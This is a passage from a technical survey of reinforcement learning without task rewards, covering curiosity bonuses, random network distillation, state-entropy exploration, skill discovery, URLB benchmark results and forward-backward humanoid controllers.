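The robot adapted to the four kinds of damage in a median of 66 seconds and 8 trials. This doesn't include the two weeks a multi-core computer took to build each map, but each robot design needs only one map. The variety in the map was essential. The team found no working gaits when it ran the same kind of trial and error directly on the 36 gait parameters.

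Maps built from six randomly picked descriptors gave similar results, so the method did not depend on one carefully chosen descriptor. The researchers had, however, written the list of 63 descriptors from which the six were drawn. Speed was also still the objective, both in the simulator and on the damaged robot.

### Combining it with deep reinforcement learning

Random changes work reasonably well for 36 numbers but improve a large neural network slowly, so newer methods use reinforcement learning to improve the policies. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) adapts PPO to train a small population of policies together. Each policy's reward changes as the other policies change, which encourages them to solve the task in different ways. On tasks with image inputs, where the large networks make most earlier quality-diversity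 methods impractical, the method performed as well as ordinary PPO and produced much more diverse policies.

Researchers usually score such methods on diversity and performance together. *Structure-Conditioned Actor-Critic Branches for Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses measures that include coverage and the QD-score in its tests on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant and a two-legged walker. Coverage reflects how much of the grid is filled, and the QD-score normally adds up the performance of the policies in all filled cells. A grid with 100 policies that score 2 each therefore has a higher QD-score (200) than one with 50 policies that score 3 each (150). These methods find many good solutions to a task, but they still use its reward.

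### Curiosity as prediction error

Novelty search compares whole episodes, but a single reinforcement-learning agent needs a reward at each step. The simplest way to reward novelty at each step is to count visits to each state. An agent that visits a state for the nth time might receive 1/√n, which is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Counting fails when states are images or lists of real numbers, because the agent almost never sees exactly the same state twice.

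Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, rewarded the agent for being unable to predict what its actions would do. A network φ turns each image into a list of features, and a second network predicts the next features from the current ones and the action. The intrinsic reward is

r = (η/2) × ‖predicted φ(s′) − actual φ(s′)‖²

where η sets the scale. If the network predicts features of (0.2, 0.5) and the real ones are (0.6, 0.2), the squared error is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, and with η = 1 the reward is 0.125. The prediction network trains on everything the agent sees, so familiar events become predictable and stop earning reward.

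An agent rewarded for its errors in predicting the image itself could earn reward forever by watching leaves move in a breeze, because their pixels are almost impossible to predict. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained φ on the task of identifying the agent's action from the images before and after it. The leaves don't help with that task, so training does not push φ to represent them. When the team replaced 40% of the image with random noise, an agent with these features still reached its goal every time, while one that predicted pixels did much worse.

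With no reward from the game, a curiosity-driven agent got through more than 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* It learned to kill or dodge enemies, probably because dying would return it to scenes it could already predict. A pit 38% of the way through the level stopped it. Jumping the pit takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and the agent had no sign that there was more to see on the other side until it made the jump.

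### Fifty-four environments without a task reward

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They used the game score only to measure the result. With the features that Pathak and colleagues had used, the agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. With features from a network that kept its random initial weights, they did so in 70%.

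They also hid the end of each episode from the agent. As with walking robots, episode length can carry a lot of information about the task. In the game Breakout, for example, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. Without that signal, agents avoided dying only because it returned them to a familiar starting scene.

Curiosity worked well in Breakout because hitting bricks creates new patterns, which are harder to predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers deliberately lead players from one new thing to the next, so novelty and score often increase together. This limits what we can conclude from the study about other environments. Random play is also a low standard for comparison, and in a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse.

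The study included one walking body, an eight-jointed Ant that the agent saw only as images. The Ant developed what the paper calls "walking-like behavior". The evidence is a video, because Burda and colleagues had no good measure of this behavior. The usual reward measures progress along a track, but a curious Ant can go in any direction.

### The noisy TV

An agent rewarded for prediction errors may get stuck on anything random. Suppose it can press a button that switches a television to one of 30 channels at random. Even a perfect model can give the next channel a probability of only 1/30. If the reward is minus the natural log of the predicted probability, the agent earns ln 30 ≈ 3.4 for each press, no matter how many times it has pressed the button. In an empty corridor, it soon earns almost nothing because it learns to predict what it will see.

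Burda and colleagues tested curiosity in a nine-room maze with a reward only at the goal. With that reward alone, the agent never found the goal. With curiosity added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. When they also added a television and an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still reached the goal consistently after long training.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains why the features that ignored random noise don't solve this problem. The agent now has the remote control, so what appears on the screen helps to identify the action it took, and training pushes φ to represent it. An early remedy, from 1991, was to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. Errors about a random channel never fall, so the agent would get no reward for watching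 one. But measuring that improvement takes a lot of computation, so the method is hard to use at scale.

### Random network distillation

A cheaper remedy is to make the agent predict something that isn't random. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used a fixed network f with random weights and trained a second network, g, to copy its output. The reward for seeing an observation x is

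r = ‖g(x) − f(x)‖²

The output of f is arbitrary, but it is always the same for the same x. After training on many similar observations, g copies f well and the reward falls. In the television example, the agent would eventually see all 30 channels, g would learn f's output for each, and random switching would bring almost no reward. A screen full of fresh static might still keep rewarding the agent, because every image is new.

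The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. With the intrinsic reward alone, agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one found 21. When the team added the game's own reward, agents averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for PPO without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player.

An agent given a bonus for failing to predict the next observation scored only 400, because it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so at the edge of a room the agent couldn't predict whether its next step would take it into the next one. This randomness acted as an unplanned noisy TV and kept triggering the bonus.

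After an agent trained with random network distillation had collected the game rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Such moments are hard to reach, so they stay rare in the agent's experience and still count as novel. The agent also struggled to plan far ahead. Finishing the level requires saving two keys for the last two doors, but the agent rarely did this because using a key immediately earned more.

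*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) points out two further drawbacks: the random network needs suitable initial weights, and the reward disappears once g has learned to copy f generally. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonus more consistent by having the agent predict samples from a normal distribution instead of one fixed output.

### Spreading visits evenly

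An agent can also maximize the entropy of the states it visits, which is highest when it visits all of them equally often. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) turns this objective into a series of ordinary rewards. A natural reward for a state is minus the log of the fraction of time the agent has spent there. If the agent has spent 80% of its time in one room and 10% in each of two others, it receives 0.22 per step in the first room and 2.30 per step in the others. The algorithm trains a policy on that reward, mixes it with the earlier policies, measures the visits again and calculates a new reward. The paper proves that the entropy gets close to its maximum within a limited number of rounds, but the proof assumes that the agent can find a nearly optimal policy for each round's reward.

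When states are images or sets of many joint angles, an agent can't tabulate how often it visits each one. In *Behavior From the Void*, Liu and Abbeel (2021) instead estimated the density of visited states from distances to nearest neighbours. Suppose the agent has stored 100 states along a line, and the third-nearest neighbour of one state is 0.3 away. Three of the 100 states lie within an interval of length 0.6, so the density is about 3 / (100 × 0.6) = 0.05. If the third neighbour were 3 away, the density would be 0.005. Entropy is the average of minus the log density, so it increases with the log of the distance.

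Their method, APT, uses the reward

r = log( 1 + average of ‖z − z_j‖ⁿ )

where z is a learned list of n features for the current state and the z_j are its k nearest neighbours in a batch of stored states. With one feature and neighbours at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the reward is log 1.2 = 0.18. With neighbours at 2, 3 and 4, it is log 4 = 1.39. Apart from the log and the exponent, this is the novelty score of Lehman and Stanley, applied to single states instead of whole episodes.

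The features matter as much as the formula, because the distance between two raw images is a poor measure of how much their contents differ. APT learns its features by giving similar values to two altered versions of the same image and dissimilar values to different images. This requires no labels, but the agent doesn't learn which differences a person would care about.

### An archive, a restless policy or a dataset

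These methods leave the designer with different things at the end of training.

| Method | What earns a high score | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | An episode unlike earlier ones | An archive of different behaviours |
| MAP-Elites | The best performance in a cell | A grid of policies, one for each filled cell |
| Curiosity and random network distillation | Surprising or unfamiliar observations | One restless policy |
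| State-entropy maximisation | States far from those already visited | A varied dataset and the policy that collected it |

An archive or a grid stores old behaviours for reuse, as in the case of the damaged robot. A curiosity-driven agent has only its current policy, and it soon stops earning reward for whatever it has mastered. After it learns to open a door, for example, later updates may overwrite the skill.

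The policy can also get much worse when the agent can't reach anything new. Pathak and colleagues let an agent trained on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* continue learning from curiosity on the third. It reached a point it couldn't pass, its reward dropped to almost zero, and its average distance fell from 319 to 98.

State-entropy methods also train a single policy, but the states it visits during training may matter more than its final behaviour. *URLB* (2021), a benchmark for learning without task rewards, classifies these methods as "data-based". *Explore, Discover and Learn* used a dataset of such states to learn skills, which is one way to get repeatable behaviours from exploration.

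### Why a complex body can't try everything

An agent that covered every state would eventually find any behaviour its designer might want, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of joints. If each of the Ant's eight joint angles could take only five values, it would have 5⁸ = 390,625 postures. At one posture per 0.05-second step, without repeats, visiting them all would take about five and a half hours of simulated time. Adding five speeds for each joint gives 5¹⁶, or about 153 billion, combinations, which would take about 240 years. The Humanoid's 17 joints give about 763 billion postures before counting speeds, and visiting those would take about 360 years at 0.015 seconds per step.

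These figures leave out the body's position on the floor and assume it can switch instantly from any posture to any other, so real coverage would take even longer. Most of the combinations are also useless, such as slightly different ways of lying on the ground with the limbs bent. An agent rewarded for reaching new states is rewarded for these just as it is for a first step, and they are much easier to reach. This is consistent with the failure of pure exploration with the Ant in METRA's experiments.

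Any workable method therefore has to ignore most differences between states. METRA favours changes that take many steps, and APT relies on learned features. Cully and colleagues summarised their robot's gait in six numbers, divided the possible values into a grid, and kept the fastest joint movements they found for each cell.

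## Do behaviours learned without a reward help on later tasks?

After training without a task reward, an agent has a set of skills, or at least a policy trained across much of its environment. Whether this training was worthwhile depends on how much it helps with downstream tasks, which have their own rewards and which the agent encounters only later. Researchers call the reward-free stage pre-training and use its results in four main ways.

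| Use | What a person supplies afterwards | What still has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best skill | A reward, or a judgement of each skill | Nothing |
| Fine-tune | A reward throughout further training | The whole policy |
| Train a controller that chooses among frozen skills | A reward throughout further training | Only the controller |
| Compute a policy from the reward (zero-shot use) | A reward formula, a goal or a motion to copy | Nothing |

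Picking a skill takes few environment steps. Scoring 50 skills, for example, takes 50,000 steps if each runs for one 1,000-step episode. But the best of the 50 may still be poor at the task.

### The first tests, with DIAYN

The DIAYN experiments of Eysenbach and colleagues covered the first three uses. For fine-tuning, they took the skill that scored highest on the standard reward for HalfCheetah, Hopper or Ant and trained it further on that reward. Averaged over five runs, this agent learned faster on all three bodies than one that started with random weights. The comparison leaves out the pre-training steps, on the assumption that steps without a reward use negligible resources or that many tasks will share the pre-training. Neither assumption holds for a designer with one task and an ordinary simulator.

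For the third use, a controller repeatedly picked a skill and ran it for a fixed number of steps. The cheetah had to jump over hurdles, and its controller picked a skill every 10 steps. The Ant had to visit five waypoints in a set order and got a reward only on reaching each one. Its controller picked a skill every 100 steps, so it made 10 choices in 1,000 steps, whereas an ordinary policy sets eight torques 1,000 times. On both tasks, the controller beat two standard algorithms and VIME, a method that adds an exploration bonus.

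The Ant did even better when the discriminator received only the Ant's centre of mass during skill learning. The skills then differed in where the Ant went, which is what a waypoint task needs. The team had to know something about the later task to choose this input.

DIAYN's discriminator can also match a skill to a demonstration by estimating which skill was most likely to produce the states an expert visited. On HalfCheetah, this worked for standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but not for a handstand.

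### A common benchmark

Each early method came with its own tasks and its own learning algorithm, so nobody could tell which intrinsic reward was best. *URLB*, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, compared eight of these methods under the same conditions. It uses three bodies: a two-legged walker that moves in a vertical plane, a quadruped and a robot arm called Jaco. Each body has four tasks, such as running, flipping or reaching a given point.

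In the benchmark, an agent first trains for up to 2 million steps on an intrinsic reward, then for 100,000 steps on the task reward. All eight methods use the same learning algorithm and differ only in the intrinsic reward. The benchmark divides each agent's final score by the score of an agent that trained on the task reward for 2 million steps. The benchmark counts as solved when agents get close to 100%.

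In 2021, the best methods reached 40% to 70%. When agents received positions and joint angles instead of images, those fine-tuned from random weights did about as well as most of the pre-trained ones. In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer pre-training left the score on the later task flat or lowered it.

The table groups the methods by type and averages their raw scores after 2 million steps of pre-training. Scores are comparable only within a row, and the row for the arm covers three of its four tasks.

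| Body and input | No pre-training | Curiosity and similar (3 methods) | State entropy (2 methods) | Skill discovery (3 methods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, images | 119 | 300 | 165 | 91 |
| Quadruped, images | 224 | 301 | 177 | 221 |
| Arm, joint readings | 109 | 123 | 123 | 49 |

Skill discovery did worse than no pre-training in every row, though only slightly on the quadruped. These are averages, and the effect of pre-training varied widely between tasks. With joint readings, random network distillation raised the quadruped's score for walking from 229 to 826. DIAYN lowered the arm's score for reaching the top left target from 116 to 11.

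*URLB* offers an explanation for the contrast with DIAYN's earlier success. In the standard Hopper and Ant tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls, which signals to the agent that staying up matters. Episodes in the benchmark have a fixed length, so the agent gets no such signal. The easiest skills to tell apart are then different ways of lying on the ground, and DIAYN had only 16 skills here, few enough that all of them could be of this kind. A larger set might have to include some that involve standing.

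This hypothesis can't fully explain the results, because DIAYN's skills helped on HalfCheetah, whose episodes never end early, and DIAYN did worst on the arm, which can't fall over. Part of the trouble may be the fine-tuning, which *URLB* treats as an open problem, especially for policies that take a skill as input.

Later tests with the same kind of tasks also found DIAYN behind. In the results of *Exploratory Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which added four Hopper tasks, random network distillation averaged 167 on the Hopper and DIAYN averaged 3. The quadruped was an exception to the general pattern, since DIAYN averaged 502 there, not far below random network distillation's 599 and well above the 167 of the prediction-error method tested on *Super Mario Bros.*

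### What raised the scores

The largest improvement came from keeping a different part of the agent, its world model. This network, which Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022) pre-trained in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, predicts what the agent's actions will lead to. The agent can then practise a task inside the model and needs far fewer steps in the real environment.

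| Method, with image inputs | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard algorithm, no pre-training | 17.7% |
| World model, no pre-training | 28.2% |
| Best method in the original benchmark | 39.0% |
| World model pre-trained with an earlier exploration method | 76.6% |
| Full method of Rajeswar and colleagues | 93.6% |

This nearly solves the benchmark by its own standard. It seems to work because a world model doesn't depend on the reward. If a leg pushes the body forward under the intrinsic reward, it also does so under the task reward. A network trained to predict future intrinsic reward predicts the wrong reward for the task, so Rajeswar and colleagues always discarded it. They kept the policy for the walker and the quadruped, where rewards are dense, but discarded it for the arm, because a policy trained to explore may keep moving away from the target.

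For the arm, the behaviour learned in pre-training was useful only for collecting data. Random actions and skill discovery were better at this than curiosity on the arm, but curiosity and state-entropy methods were better on the other two bodies.

Researchers still use the benchmark, but with different rules. *SEMDICE* (2025) followed the original protocol with joint readings and smaller networks, and found that a new way of maximising state entropy gave better results after fine-tuning than the older methods. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents on 16 tasks with four bodies, without fine-tuning. These agents learn from images that four exploration methods collected earlier. Results under these rules aren't comparable with the 93.6%.

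### Where skills sit among all possible policies

In their geometric study, Eysenbach and colleagues showed that skills which maximise mutual information can be poor when the agent simply picks the best one for a later task, but in one sense ideal as a starting point for fine-tuning.

For example, a robot might move between a kitchen, a bedroom and a hall, with passers-by repeatedly pushing it out of the hall. It has three policies, each meant to maximise the time the robot spends in one place.

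| Policy | Time in kitchen | Time in bedroom | Time in hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Bedroom | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Hall | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Each row is a point with three coordinates. Any mixture of achievable points is also achievable. For example, some policy spends 45% of its time in the kitchen, 45% in the bedroom and 10% in the hall, which is halfway between the first two rows. If these three policies are the extremes, the achievable points fill the triangle between them. With more states, they fill the flat-faced solid of visit frequencies described earlier, called a polytope.

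When a reward depends only on the state, a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of its visit frequencies. Some corner of the set of achievable visit frequencies therefore always gives the highest average reward, and each corner is best for some reward. For example, if only the hall earns a reward, the hall policy is best because it averages 0.2 per step, while the others average 0.1.

The mutual information between skills and states equals the average divergence of each skill's state frequencies from the average frequencies across skills. The divergence of frequencies p from frequencies q is the sum of p log(p/q) over the states. If the robot uses the kitchen and bedroom policies equally often, their average is (45%, 45%, 10%), and each policy diverges from it by 0.9 × log 2 = 0.62. The hall policy diverges from that average by only 0.04. Using all three policies equally often would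 lower the mutual information from 0.62 to about 0.43.

A method that maximises mutual information therefore learns the kitchen and bedroom skills but not the hall skill. Both learned skills are at corners, because moving a skill outwards increases its divergence, but the hall's corner is too close to the average to be worth including. Neither skill is the best policy for a later task in the hall. The limit on the number of skills makes this worse in larger problems, where the corners can vastly outnumber the states. Eysenbach and colleagues knew of no practical algorithm that finds a policy for every corner, and they showed that including actions in the mutual information doesn't solve the problem.

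The average of the skills, by contrast, is the best starting point for an unknown task, in the sense that it minimises the distance to the farthest policy the task might require. In the example, the average (45%, 45%, 10%) has a distance of 0.62 to the kitchen and bedroom policies and 0.04 to the hall policy. Any other starting point is farther than 0.62 from at least one of them. For instance, the kitchen policy never enters the bedroom, so the distance from it to the bedroom policy is infinite.

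The theorem makes this exact by adding two quantities, the shortfall from the best possible reward after learning and the divergence between the old visit frequencies and the new ones. The total for the worst possible task is lowest when learning starts from the skills' average. An agent can produce this average by running a skill picked at random with the probabilities that maximise mutual information.

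The theorem doesn't conflict with the poor results in *URLB*, because it assumes an idealised learner, whereas a real agent has to explore to find out how each change to its network affects the states it visits. The theorem also concerns the worst possible task, which may be one that nobody wants done. A designer who expects to need walking and running would rather start from behaviours closer to those.

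### Computing a policy from a reward

An agent could avoid the limits of a fixed list of skills by learning a continuous range of policies and a formula for selecting the right one for a given reward. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) did this with forward-backward representations. As in skill discovery, the policy takes a list of numbers z as an extra input, but here z represents a reward.

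The method trains two networks. The forward network F(s, a, z) summarises where the agent will go if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy for z. The backward network B(s′) summarises how a state s′ can be reached. Training adjusts them until

F(s, a, z)ᵀ B(s′) × ρ(s′) ≈ expected discounted number of visits to s′

where ρ(s′) is the share of the training data that comes from s′. None of this uses a reward. When someone later supplies a reward r, the agent computes

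z_r = E[ r(s) B(s) ]

as an average over states from the training data. In each state, it then takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z_r)ᵀ z_r.

The formula works because the return is also a sum of rewards weighted by visits. Replacing the visits with FᵀBρ gives Fᵀ E[rB], which is Fᵀz_r. So at each step the agent takes the action with the highest expected return, given that it follows the same policy afterwards. A policy that always does this can't be improved and is therefore optimal.

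For example, a robot in a kitchen can stay there or go to the bedroom. γ is 0.9, and half the training data comes from each room. B is (1, 0) for the kitchen and (0, 1) for the bedroom. If the reward per step is 3 in the kitchen and 1 in the bedroom, then z_r = ½ × 3 × (1, 0) + ½ × 1 × (0, 1) = (1.5, 0.5). The policy for this z always returns to the kitchen.

| Action now | Discounted steps in kitchen | Discounted steps in bedroom | F | Fᵀz_r |
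|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 0 | (20, 0) | 30 |
| Leave | 9.1 | 0.9 | (18.2, 1.8) | 28.2 |

The last column shows the true return of each choice. For leaving, it is 9.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 28.2. The robot stays. If the designer swaps the two rewards, z_r becomes (0.5, 1.5), F describes a policy that heads for the bedroom, and the robot leaves at once without further training.

To reach a goal, the agent uses z = B(goal). To make it avoid certain states on the way, the designer subtracts a multiple of B(state) from z for each one.

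If the networks are large enough and make no errors, the resulting policy is optimal for every reward. If they do make errors, the policy's return is at most 3ε/(1 − γ) below the best achievable for rewards no larger than 1, where ε is the average error in the predicted visits and γ is the discount factor. For example, if γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the agent's return is within 3 of the best achievable, and the highest possible return is 100.

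The method has weaknesses that matter more for a robot with many joints. It needs data from all the relevant states but has no way of collecting it. It also compresses the whole reward into z, which had around 100 numbers in the navigation experiments, and loses any part of the reward that is unrelated to B. If B encoded only which room the robot is in, a reward for raising its arm would have no effect unless raised arms happened to be more common in certain rooms in the data. Touati and Ollivier suggest training B only on the features that later rewards will depend on. For the game *Ms. Pac-Man*, they used the player's position, so the agent could handle any reward based on position but no others.

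In February 2026, *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* proposed a simpler version that takes only one step of policy improvement instead of learning the best policy for every z at once. On average, it performed about 1.4 times as well as the original. It matched or beat earlier methods on 5 of 10 sets of tasks, but some methods that explicitly learn distances to goals were better at reaching goals from coordinate inputs.

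### Humanoids that take a reward as input

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), the paper behind Meta's Motivo model, objects to purely unsupervised training on complex bodies because a humanoid that explores on its own mostly falls over, so a forward-backward model would learn mainly about falling. The training method therefore keeps the learned policies close to a dataset of recorded motions, which have no reward labels but show the agent what sort of movement to learn about. The resulting model could make a simulated humanoid copy a motion, reach a pose or maximise a given reward without retraining.

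Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, moved this approach to a real robot, the Unitree G1, and controlled all 29 of its joints. The data consisted of 40 motion-capture recordings, each several minutes long, which the team adapted to the robot's body. During training in simulation, the policy served three purposes at once:

- to maximise Fᵀz for many random values of z
- to move in a way that a discriminator couldn't tell from the recordings
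- to avoid a set of hand-written penalties, such as one for driving a joint to its limit

The simulator also varied the robot's mass, friction and sensor noise so that the policy would survive the move to hardware.

This robustness reduced performance. Compared with an idealised version that had full information and an unvarying simulator, the robust model was 2.5% worse at copying motions, 10.7% worse at reaching poses and 25.9% worse at maximising rewards, where its average return over 500 steps fell from 299 to 222. In a different simulator, it averaged 207. Many of the rewards were sparse, so small errors greatly reduced the return. The results also depended on which stored states the model used to compute z. For one of the two rewards examined closely, a few samples of these states led to very poor behaviour.

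Given a short reward formula for each task, a single model made the real G1 robot walk at commanded speeds, raise its wrists to a given height, sit and crouch. Adding two formulas together made the robot walk backwards with its arms raised. It also copied dances and got up after someone pulled it to the ground. The evidence is from demonstrations on selected tasks, without success rates.

When the computed z isn't good enough, the team can search for a better one in simulation without changing the network. They attached 4 kg to the robot's torso and had it stand on one leg. It lost its balance and hit something within 5 seconds with the original z, but stood for more than 15 seconds with the improved one. A similar search reduced the tracking error of a leap on a floor with different friction by about 29%.

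Li and colleagues acknowledge that what the robot can do, and how well, depends on the motions in the training data. The model could still follow motions when tested on 175 recordings from outside the training set. These results support pre-training without a task reward, but they don't show that pre-training works without human guidance.

### Evidence without motion recordings

The GenDa skills described earlier needed no motion data. Park and colleagues trained a controller to choose among them, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. On robots with coordinate inputs, they trained it for only 20,000 steps. The controller could learn from this sparse reward, which is good evidence that the skills made the task easier. With image inputs, they trained it for 40,000 steps, and the humanoid then reached its goal from random starting points 30% of the time, compared with 16%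 for METRA and 18% for CSF.

Shorter pre-training was enough for the simple tasks but not for the hardest one. After 2 million steps of skill learning, the humanoid solved the hard maze 14% of the time, compared with 41% after 10 million. All of these tests were in simulation, and most involved moving to a place, the kind of behaviour GenDa's distance-based objective favours.

Skill discovery without recordings has also been used on real robots. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* trained 100 skills in simulation for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. The method is a variant of DIAYN with three discriminators. One receives only the body's velocity and rotation, one only its tilt, and one only data from the joints. A skill earns a high reward only if all three discriminators can identify it.

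The researchers ran each skill for 20 seconds, divided the range of each measured quantity into 50 intervals and counted how many intervals the skills reached.

| Discriminator sees | Share of intervals reached |
|---|---|
| Velocity and rotation | 42.9% |
| Velocity, rotation and tilt | 49.6% |
| Everything, with one discriminator | 22.2% |
| Everything, split among three discriminators | 58.7% |

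The single discriminator that received all the inputs gave the fastest-rising reward and the lowest coverage. Most of its skills were different motionless poses, because joint angles alone could distinguish them. The problem that led to METRA therefore also occurs on a realistic robot model.

Photographs show the real A1 carrying out some of the skills from the three-discriminator version. The paper reports no success rate on the hardware and no later task, so the experiment shows that such skills can run on a real robot but not that they are useful there. Besides the skill reward, the policy also received hand-weighted penalties for bouncing, rocking, torque, joint acceleration, jerky commands and collisions, much like those in an ordinary walking reward.

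### What postponing the reward gains

Someone still has to supply a reward, a goal, a demonstration or a choice before any of these agents can do a particular task. Pre-training postpones that step, which can be valuable.

Pre-training without a reward can reduce the total training needed when an agent has to learn several tasks. Under *URLB*'s rules, pre-training once and fine-tuning on four tasks takes 2.4 million steps, compared with 8 million for training on each task separately. For a single task, it takes 2.1 million steps instead of 2 million. The number of steps that need a reward falls further, from 2 million to 100,000 per task, which matters if a person has to judge the behaviour. These reductions are useful only if the fine-tuned agent performs well enough, and in 2021 most did not.

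The later reward can also be simpler. A controller that can already walk doesn't need a reward for each step. It can learn from a single reward for reaching the goal, which a designer is much less likely to get wrong than a sum of ten weighted terms. With BFM-Zero, the reward formula for raising a wrist doesn't need terms for joint limits or balance, because pre-training has already dealt with them. The designer still has to write those penalties, but once per robot instead of once per task.

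A designer can also watch the learned skills before choosing one. Watching all 100 of the A1's skills for 20 seconds each would take about 33 minutes. The designer can then judge the behaviour itself instead of predicting what behaviour a reward will produce, which the Hungry Thirsty study found even experts do badly. With a forward-backward model, the designer can change the reward formula and see the new behaviour immediately, without another training run.

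Learning behaviours without a reward doesn't correct mistakes in the reward used later. If the formula scores crashing higher than staying parked, a forward-backward agent will compute a policy that crashes. If the formula is incomplete, something else determines part of the behaviour. Li and colleagues gave the G1 one reward for raising its arms and computed z from different random samples of stored states. The robot produced several different behaviours, depending on the sample, because the reward didn't specify which one the designer wanted.

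## Where do human choices enter when no task reward is written?

Skill discovery leaves the task out of the objective, but it still depends on human choices. Eysenbach and colleagues wrote that DIAYN's objective needs no hand-designed distance measure and "can be applied to any RL task without additional engineering". A person still decides which numbers go into the objective, what the simulated world looks like and how to score the results, and each decision can favour some behaviours over others.

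| Choice | Typical example | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| What the discriminator sees | Only the Ant's position on the floor | Going to different places |
| Behaviour descriptor | The share of time each foot touches the ground | Different gaits |
| Distance between states | The fewest steps from one state to another | Slow, large changes, such as crossing a floor |
| When an episode ends | As soon as the robot falls | Staying upright |
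| Look of the floor | Colours that change from place to place | Skills based on position, when the agent sees only images |
| Score for comparing methods | The number of floor squares visited | Methods that travel |

### Telling the agent that position matters

By default, DIAYN's discriminator receives the whole state as input, so two Ant skills can differ in any of more than 100 numbers. If it receives only the Ant's position, two skills can differ only by going to different places. Researchers call this restriction the x-y prior. Eysenbach and colleagues used it in one experiment and Sharma and colleagues in another. A related method, x-y omission, hides the position from the policy, so that a skill moves the body in the same way wherever the Ant is.

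*Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) tested the effect of the x-y prior by training an Ant to learn five skills, first with the prior and then with a discriminator or prediction model that used the whole state. Without the prior, DADS covered about 75% less ground and DIAYN about 40% less. In both cases the Ant was also penalized for effort, which discourages travel, so the size of the loss might differ in a test with no task reward at all. Park and colleagues used no such penalty in their LSD experiments, where DIAYN and DADS learned only to hold poses unless they had the prior.

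For a robot arm, the equivalent hint is to give the discriminator only the object's coordinates. Park and colleagues report in their CSD paper that earlier methods mostly fail to learn to handle objects without this hint.

According to the LSD paper, the hint has two drawbacks: somebody has to know which numbers matter, and the agent ignores every behaviour that doesn't change them. With the x-y prior, for example, an Ant gets no reward for learning to flip over on the spot.

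Better objectives have made this hint less necessary, since agents trained with LSD travelled further without it than those trained with DIAYN and DADS did with it. But LSD relies on straight-line distance, which depends on units. If the simulator reported position in centimetres instead of metres, each metre travelled would count a hundred times as much. Park and colleagues therefore rescaled every number in the state, using averages and spreads from 10,000 runs of a random policy. They acknowledge that the skills still depend on the range of each rescaled number.

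Unlike straight-line distance, temporal distance doesn't depend on units, and the choice between them can have a large effect. *COLLIE*, which adds human labels to METRA's objective, earns one point for each safe floor square its skills visit and loses one for each unsafe square. Replacing temporal distance with straight-line distance lowered the score from 1,333 to 658 for an Ant that was supposed to head north, and from 216 to 104 for a HalfCheetah that was supposed not to flip over.

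### Letting the algorithm choose the descriptor

In MAP-Elites, the designer's knowledge enters through the behaviour descriptor. An algorithm called AURORA learns the descriptor instead. It trains a network to compress each robot's recorded trajectory into a few numbers and reconstruct the trajectory from them. Those numbers serve as the descriptor.

*Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* compared MAP-Elites and AURORA on an Ant rewarded for running forward. MAP-Elites used a hand-chosen description of each gait, the share of time each foot spent on the ground. AURORA received the full trajectories without these shares and compressed each trajectory into five numbers. Its QD-score, which combines variety and performance, was 36% lower (582,000 against 908,000). That comparison favours MAP-Elites, because the score measured variety in foot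 contact, which nothing in AURORA specifically encouraged. AURORA's best runner earned more reward than MAP-Elites' best (505 against 425), and its collection of gaits performed almost as well as MAP-Elites' when gravity or the strength of one leg changed.

Removing the human choice therefore did little harm here, at least for providing spare gaits. Both algorithms still used a reward for running forward to decide which gaits to keep.

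### Floors, falls and floor squares

When a robot learns from camera images, a floor whose colour changes gradually makes its location visible in the images, so a method that rewards large changes can reward travel. On a plain floor, the images look much the same wherever the robot stands.

In the GenDa tests, a quadruped without the compressed state lost more than half its coverage on single-colour floors. The researchers changed the floor after training, so the loss shows how much the finished skills relied on colour, but not whether the robot could have learned to travel on a plain floor.

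Human choices also enter through rules about falling, because a fall that ends the episode ends the reward too. Some researchers add a bonus for staying alive. In the LSD experiments on the Humanoid, Park and colleagues set this bonus at 0.03 per step for most skill-discovery methods and 30 per step for an exploration method. They found that the small bonus made little difference.

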